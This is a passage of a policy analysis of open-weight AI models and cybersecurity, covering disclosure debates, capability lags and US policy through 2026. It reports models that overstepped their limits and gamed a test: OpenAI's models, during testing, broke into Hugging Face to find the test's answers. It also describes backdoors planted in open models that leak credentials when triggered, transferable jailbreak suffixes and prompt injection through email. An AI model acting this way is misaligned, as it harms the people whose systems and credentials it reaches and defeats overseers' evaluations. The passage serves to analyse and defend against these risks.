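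This settled when to disclose flaws that a company can patch, but not what to do about flaws it can't. In 2003, a computer-security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

AI researchers borrowed the language of this debate in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, then released them in stages. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the model to show that the delay was futile, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. That wait gives a company time to patch the flaw, but OpenAI was worried about fake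 reviews and news articles, and no company could fix readers' tendency to believe fluent text.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if attackers know its design. It does not settle the matter either, because it does not require anyone to publish the design. An AI company that follows it has to plan for the theft of its weights. This risk is realistic, since Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023 and the weights leaked a week later. A model whose safeguards disappear after a little retraining does not meet the principle, whether or not its developer publishes it.

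### What reviewers can and cannot find in weights

A reviewer can read source code and point to the line that fails to check a password. Model weights are harder to review by reading, because a model may have 7 billion of them and hardly any mean anything alone. Researchers therefore study weights mostly by experiment.

Having many reviewers still helps. Seger and colleagues distinguish simple bugs, such as a login error, from complex safety problems, such as a dangerous ability that appears only after someone retrains the model or connects it to other software. Companies can find many simple bugs by paying outsiders to report them. For complex problems, having many people experiment with the weights is more useful. A trial bounty for ChatGPT, whose weights were closed, attracted more than 1,500 submissions but seemed to reveal few problems that OpenAI's testers had not already noticed.

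Experiments are much less reliable when someone has deliberately hidden the problem. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the team ran the model in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, the trigger caused it to hand over a project's credentials. In another study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Both demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how common it is.

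Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens, from a vocabulary of 32,000. The number of possible sequences is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²²

and a tester who tried a million of them at random would have almost no chance of finding the right one. Programmers can hide backdoors in source code too, but there a reviewer can at least read the malicious instruction.

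In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its developer published, which protects against altered copies, but it cannot show that the original was clean. Researchers at the security company F5 point out that developers usually do not disclose their training data, so users have to trust that nobody tampered with the data.

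### Patches that users may not want

A software patch usually removes a flaw completely, but retraining a model often only makes a bad behaviour less frequent, partly because developers may not know what caused it. A company that hosts a closed model can at least give every user the improved version at once. Tse and colleagues note that an update to an open model works only if the people who built on the old version choose to adopt it.

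Many users of open-source software also neglect updates, but they have a reason to install them because a patch usually protects the person who installs it. Seger and colleagues observe that a safety update to a model often removes an ability. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art would lose that ability by installing a version that refuses to produce it, and a criminal has good reason to keep the old version.

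The open-source argument therefore applies best to flaws that harm the user. For example, a company whose AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails is the victim and will want a fix. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend surrounding an open model with filters, access limits and human oversight, which the company can update faster than the weights. However, these safeguards do not restrain a person who wants harmful answers from the model.

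Sometimes the model has no flaw to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The speech software worked properly, and the criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. That habit is useful and hard to change. Software that detects artificial voices could help, but it might require monitoring telephone calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

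Attackers can also learn to evade detection. A University of Washington team built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, and a detector for them. When the team filtered out the articles the detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them first.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe turned these differences into questions about any publication that people could misuse. The questions about attackers are whether they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or heard about it from each other, whether they can understand and apply it, and what else they would need. Publication most helps people who have the skill to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it.

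Who benefits from a publication depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight helps experts who were close to reaching it themselves, working code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Seger and colleagues estimate that Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while a 750-word prompt costs 0.2 to 6 cents to run.

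How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, whether they can use the new knowledge, and how many more people will now work on a solution. An effective solution must also exist and be cheap enough to deploy widely. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour protect itself from one.

The table answers these questions for three kinds of publication. The answers for software follow Shevlane and Dafoe, and the others extend their reasoning to cases they did not discuss.

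| Question | Software flaw | Jailbreak algorithm | Weights of a capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are fairly easy to find | Often, by combining published attacks | Rarely, unless a similar model is already open |
| What else do they need? | Little, if they have working attack code | A model to run it on, and transfer if the target is closed | Computers, and any materials or skills the crime requires |
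| What do defenders gain? | The location of the flaw | A stronger test for their defences | A model they can adapt and run privately |
| Is there a fix? | Usually a complete one | Usually a partial one | It depends on the harm |
| Does the fix spread? | Yes, through updates | Quickly on hosted services, slowly elsewhere | Not to copies that attackers hold |

The case for publishing a jailbreak algorithm is fairly strong. Researchers have used one such algorithm, GCG, for years to expose weak defences. Coordinated disclosure also works reasonably well, because a company that hosts a model can prepare before the paper appears. Seger and colleagues, however, cite GCG as evidence that releasing one model can expose weaknesses in others, because its suffixes transferred to closed models.

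The security case is less clear for model weights than for open-source software. Large technology companies can train their own models, so a release helps their defences less than it helps those of a small security team. A release helps attackers most when the model can do nearly all the work, such as writing a fraudulent message, and less when they would still need a laboratory.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Writing in 2020, they reasoned from general features of the technology and did not measure harm. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a release that makes misuse worse could still be worthwhile.

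### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) also centres on whether attackers could succeed without open models. It defines marginal risk as the harm that open models add beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. For instance, an open model might give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but this adds little risk if the same information is easy to find on the internet. The paper proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk and applies them to two kinds of misuse.

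| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | People who target acquaintances or public figures |
| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| Describe existing defences | Layered security and payments for reporting flaws | Websites remove known images |
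| Look for evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Many images of specific people, with documented harm |
| Judge how easily new defences could help | Models also help defenders find flaws | The models can run on a phone, so stopping their spread is rarely feasible |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Misuse can move to private or encrypted services |

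They judged the marginal risk low for searching for software flaws and considerable for the images. The low rating dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that defenders stay ahead, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. The rating for images is more durable, because copies of the models that produce them will remain available whatever developers do next.

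Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to review seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it does not show, without further evidence, that open models increase the risk. They also warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

The method has a weakness when developers apply it to one release at a time. If each new open model increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 5% over the previous one, no single release looks alarming, but after ten the number has risen by 63%. Shevlane and Dafoe foresaw this problem in the argument that someone else will publish anyway, and they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

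Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their steps do not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Who has to prove their case?

Seger and colleagues would put more of the burden on the developer. They accepted in 2023 that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks, such as substantial help with biological weapons. But they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might, because dangerous abilities often surprise developers and nobody can undo a release. They concluded that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, at least initially, and should look for safer ways to provide the same benefits. Their paper, assessed on its discussion of cyberattacks, was among the six studies that Kapoor and colleagues found incomplete.

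The US government considered both positions in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, received 332 public comments before reporting to the president. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the report also called quantifying the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult".

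Waiting for evidence is risky when a release is irreversible, and NTIA admitted that proof of a danger might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model. Its recommendation that the government measure how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones reduces this problem. If the delay is several months, officials can test today's closed models to learn what open ones will soon be able to do.

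In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", so the advice did not cover later models. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the report.

### Tiers of access

Several proposals fall between publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) suggest three tiers. Anyone could download the less capable models in the lowest tier, which is meant for learning. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models, subject to registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability increases. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and every use would be logged.

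A model's tier would depend on its abilities, how independently it acts, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The model would be placed in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer could not get looser rules by calling a powerful model educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to make these decisions.

They would also test whether a model's safeguards survive hostile retraining, because tests of the original model reveal little about its modified copies. A model that failed would get the narrowest access its tier allows or be moved provisionally to a higher tier. Since no safeguard has yet held against a determined attacker, this rule could restrict many models that developers now publish freely.

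Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, had already proposed that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. For models above an agreed risk threshold, they suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, under controls similar to those on medical data at UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Tse and colleagues, who focus on testing before release, argue that open models should trigger precautions at lower levels of dangerous ability than closed ones, because the developer cannot add controls later.

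All of this would require reliable tests, money to run the access programmes, and cooperation between countries. Özcan and colleagues use an example from 2025 to show why cooperation matters. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure that danger, but no common standard required anyone to test DeepSeek's model for it.

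Approved downloads also depend on every recipient keeping the weights secure. If 200 recipients each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A sandbox avoids this risk, but researchers then need the developer's permission for their experiments.

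## Do open models help those who defend computer systems more than those who attack them?

Published evidence does not yet show whether open models help defenders or attackers more. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs to users. The balance therefore depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones, who can use the closed ones, and how quickly people can repair software.

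### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, dozens of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They expect open models to let many teams find and fix flaws, and they warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

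Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He rejected a ban, partly because the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the letter, but doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy.

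That example is weak evidence about computers, where programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks. The letter's case is also weak, because it contains no measurements and relies on the success of open-source software, which is only partly comparable to model weights. The signatories never quite claim that defenders gain more than attackers, so the two positions are closer than they appeared in the public argument.

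They differ most over what should happen before a release. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Amodei's rule could restrict open models more than closed ones, because a company whose closed model fails a test can add filters or limit who uses it, whereas users of an open model can remove its safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post by a self-described neutral, notes that Anthropic supports only open models without dangerous capabilities, and reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

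### Commercial interests and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's business model helps predict its position on open-weight models. NVIDIA sells chips, so every additional model can bring it customers. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and cheap open ones could reduce their profit margins as both prepare to go public. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, although most of their models are closed, and Amodei denies that he wants protection from competitors.

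On the day of Amodei's reply, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that share tools for protecting software and AI agents. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", but accepts that the world also needs closed models. The members' contributions include a Microsoft system in which several AI agents search for bugs and debate whether they are real, and digitally signed patches from IBM and Red Hat. Signed patches are useful whether or not a model's weights are public, so the alliance's work only partly supports the case for open models.

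The Next Web counted 37 founding members and reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were absent. Z.ai, the Chinese company whose open model was the alliance's main example, was also absent. Amazon has since joined.

### The Hugging Face investigation

That example came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events, and the company wanted to use AI agents to analyse it.

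The staff first tried leading closed models through commercial services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the services blocked requests containing real attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They estimate that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

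NVIDIA and others cited the case as proof that defenders need open models. The case does show that a safeguard designed to stop attackers can also stop a defender in an emergency, and that a local model avoids this problem. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a local model before they need it.

The case is much weaker evidence about who gains more overall. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual filters, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The attack involved neither open weights nor a jailbroken public service. A closed developer's mistake caused the break-in, so the case is evidence against the idea that keeping weights private is enough for safety. But it doesn't show how often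 criminals would use a model like GLM-5.2, which would analyse stolen data for them as readily as for defenders.

There was also a possible alternative to using an open model. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved defenders wider use of its models. Earlier membership might have prevented some of the refusals, though Hugging Face would still have had to send its logs to an outside company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaint on to the companies concerned.

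### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, published its first public comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

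GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

The second kind of test used simulated computer networks. One network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires an attacker to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best closed models for hacking.

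AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model may stall from poor planning over long tasks rather than a lack of hacking skill. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that a model could successfully attack a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

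The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length network run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

### Time to prepare, or a warning?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. If the best closed model can find a certain kind of flaw today, its users have a few months to find and repair such flaws before criminals can download a model that does the same. A post on Astral Codex Ten takes a similar view and puts the lag at about six months. The post argues that a ban now would be premature, because governments will react strongly to the first serious attacks and hacking is unlikely to cause irreversible damage before then. It acknowledges that this reasoning is weaker for biological weapons,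 where progress might be so fast that no small disasters occur first to prompt governments to act.

Within months, open models may give anyone the abilities that closed models have now, without the developer's supervision, and this lag has been shrinking. The lag gives a head start only to people who can use the best closed models. A hospital or volunteer programmer who has to wait for the open version gets it at the same time as criminals.

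The measurement covers open models that had caught up with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier, so it does not predict how long the next lag will be. In April, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps yet, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than its predecessors. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but the jump could take longer to copy than earlier gains.

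An early check came in July, three months after Mythos Preview, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test, models had to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

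K3 did, however, complete the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten runs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) credits Mythos Preview as the first model to finish an attack of this kind, so on this measure an open model followed within about three months. The most reliable closed models finished in six or seven runs out of ten. Reliability matters less to an attacker who can try again cheaply. If K3 succeeded once in ten runs and each run cost $46, as with GLM-5.2, an attacker would pay

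$46 / 0.1 = $460

for each success on average. One success in ten is too little data for a precise rate, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

### Open models on flaws that Mythos Preview found

The security company AISLE tested more directly whether defenders need the best closed model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described several flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code containing two of these flaws to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight.

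All eight models found the first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD's programmers had adopted. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the first flaw perfectly, classified the code as safe.

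Fort had already done much of the work by selecting the code. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw among many files, while the small models were given one function and could guess that something was wrong with it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models also received detailed hints about what to look for. AISLE later built a simple program that uses small models to scan whole codebases without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program found the FreeBSD flaw again, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers part of the objection, but AISLE's business is finding flaws with a range of models, so it benefits if the choice of model matters little.

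A reader of the first study suggested also testing the models on the patched FreeBSD code. Fort ran six of the models three times on each version.

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
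| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Some of their apparent success on the original code may therefore reflect a tendency to report a flaw in anything that looks suspicious.

These results and the tests of K3 suggest that open models were closer to the best closed ones at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Fort likewise found that the small models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw but did not reproduce Mythos Preview's most inventive step. He did not test whether they could carry out an attack. This gap in open models' abilities favours defenders for now, because they can repair a flaw without exploiting it. It gives little protection against a skilled criminal, who can use an open model to find a flaw and then write the attack without its help.

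### How fast defenders can repair what models find

A flaw stays dangerous until someone has confirmed it, written a fix that doesn't break anything else, and persuaded users to install it. Cheap models speed up the search for flaws much more than they speed up these later steps. Fort writes that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty because it received so many false reports. AISLE judges its own work by how many of its reports a project's maintainers accept.

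Even a fairly low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a small team. Suppose a model scans 1,000 functions, of which ten contain a real flaw. If it finds all ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, the maintainers receive

10 + 0.05 × 990 ≈ 60 reports

and five out of six are wrong. An attacker who runs the same scan can simply try each candidate on a private copy of the software and keep whatever works. Defenders can automate some of this checking too, but they still have to repair every serious flaw.

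How much defenders benefit from the lag also depends on how quickly they can repair flaws. Suppose they use a closed model to find 1,200 serious flaws and can repair 150 a month. If a comparable open model appears after seven months, 150 flaws remain, compared with 600 if it appears after four. Users who haven't installed the patches are exposed in either case. Projects with few maintainers may therefore benefit more from help with checking reports and writing patches than from a better model for finding flaws.

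Some current programmes reflect this. Alongside Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to organisations that secure open-source software. The donations can pay for people, but they are much smaller than the credits. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic protections as well as AI-assisted defence, and AISI repeats this advice in its study.

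### Vetted access to closed models

A developer can also give its best model to selected defenders before anyone else. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which gave a group of technology companies access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber accepts applications from security teams. Participants get a more capable model than any open one, while the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. If the developer selects well, defenders gain months to prepare without criminals getting the same tool, which an open release cannot provide.

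Selecting the right defenders in advance is difficult. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in, although the site holds a large share of the world's open models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Small open-source projects are easy to overlook, and a flaw in one can affect thousands of companies that use its code.

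Access to closed models can also end suddenly. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. The public had no access to either model during those 18 days. A security team that depended on them would have needed a substitute, but nobody can withdraw a model that the team has already downloaded.

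Governments may also influence who gets access. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can volunteer to show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to work with officials to choose those partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing. But later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls had made such requests hard to refuse, and warns that officials could favour political allies when approving partners. The Center, a critic of the administration, gives no example of such favouritism, but the risk is real as long as the selection rules are secret.

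Defenders can combine vetted access to closed models with the use of open ones. A company could use the best closed model to search its software for flaws, and keep an open model on its own machines for sensitive data and for emergencies when the closed service refuses requests or becomes unavailable. NVIDIA recommends roughly this arrangement. It doesn't address Amodei's concern, because attackers could still use the open model.

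### Government decisions since October 2026

The US government has so far put more pressure on Chinese developers than on open-weight models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent backed open models in July but added that "open source is not open season on American IP", as Defense One (2026) reported. He was referring to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Officials had accused Moonshot of using it to copy Anthropic's Fable.

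On 19 October, the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on them, from their systems. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026), a commentary, says the stated concern is the transfer of sensitive data to China. That risk is greatest when people use DeepSeek's own service. Hugging Face avoided the risk when using another Chinese model because it ran the weights itself. The order does not stop private companies from using DeepSeek.

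In November the Trump administration considered making American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. The report's three unnamed sources said the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions. It was not clear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would affect businesses such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but not criminals.

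Chip exports received more attention, which fits another of Amodei's requests, to keep advanced chips from China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, and a push by both parties in Congress to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. Such controls could slow the development of Chinese open models but would not affect those already released.

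There has been less movement on mandatory testing. The government reportedly completed its voluntary framework for the most capable models in August but has not published it. Conner wrote in October that this left it unclear which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). クラウド Watch, a Japanese trade publication, had reported in August that open-weight models fall outside the review. If so, the review misses the models that are hardest for developers to correct after release. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), or by early February 2027. Meanwhile, the industry has kept campaigning. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models and emphasised their lower cost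 (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).
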